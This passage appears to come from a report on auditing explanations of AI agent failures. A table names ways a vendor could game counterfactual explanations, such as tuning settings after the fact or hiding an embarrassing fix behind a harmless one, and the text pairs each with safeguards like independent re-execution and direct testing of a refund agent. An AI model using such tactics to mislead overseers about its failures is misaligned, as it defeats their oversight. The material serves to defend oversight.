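| Fixing the distance, search window, failure test and search budget in advance | Choosing the settings after seeing which fix they favor | Settings that favored the vendor from the start, and private trials before the vendor fixed them |
| Showing the full set of fixes | Hiding an embarrassing fix behind a harmless one | Fixes the search could not find, such as changes to documents or tools, and lists too long to read |
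| Independent re-execution | Reporting fixes that don't work | Fixes the vendor never mentions, and runs that an outsider cannot restore |
| Placebos | Presenting a lucky recovery as a repair | The choice among fixes that really work |
| Bounds over causal models | Choosing the causal model that gives the convenient answer | Causes missing from every model, and ranges too wide to settle the question |

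A vendor can fix the settings with little effort before the first failure occurs. Hinns and colleagues recommend setting the search budget as a number of evaluations, because a time limit gives different results on different hardware. The random seeds should also be recorded beforehand. Hinns and colleagues would prefer shared standards for each industry, so that individual vendors don't choose the settings.

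Barocas and colleagues warn that companies will resist showing every fix, because outsiders could reconstruct a model from enough counterfactuals about it. They argue that a company should at least disclose how it generates its explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the recipient's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

Re-execution protects the overseer much better if the outsider runs a new search instead of only repeating the vendor's replays, because among these safeguards, only a search the vendor doesn't control can find a fix the vendor left out. The outsider needs access to the agent and to a saved copy of the run. The shop can do part of this itself, since it controls its own folder and instructions. It can try deleting the 2025 policy in a test copy and, separately, telling the agent to check which policy is in force, then see which change helps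 more.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that explanations are the right tool when interests conflict, and would rather test a system's decisions directly. For the refund agent, this would mean giving it a few hundred test tickets with an outdated policy in the folder and counting the wrong refunds, which the vendor can't change by choosing a different explanation.
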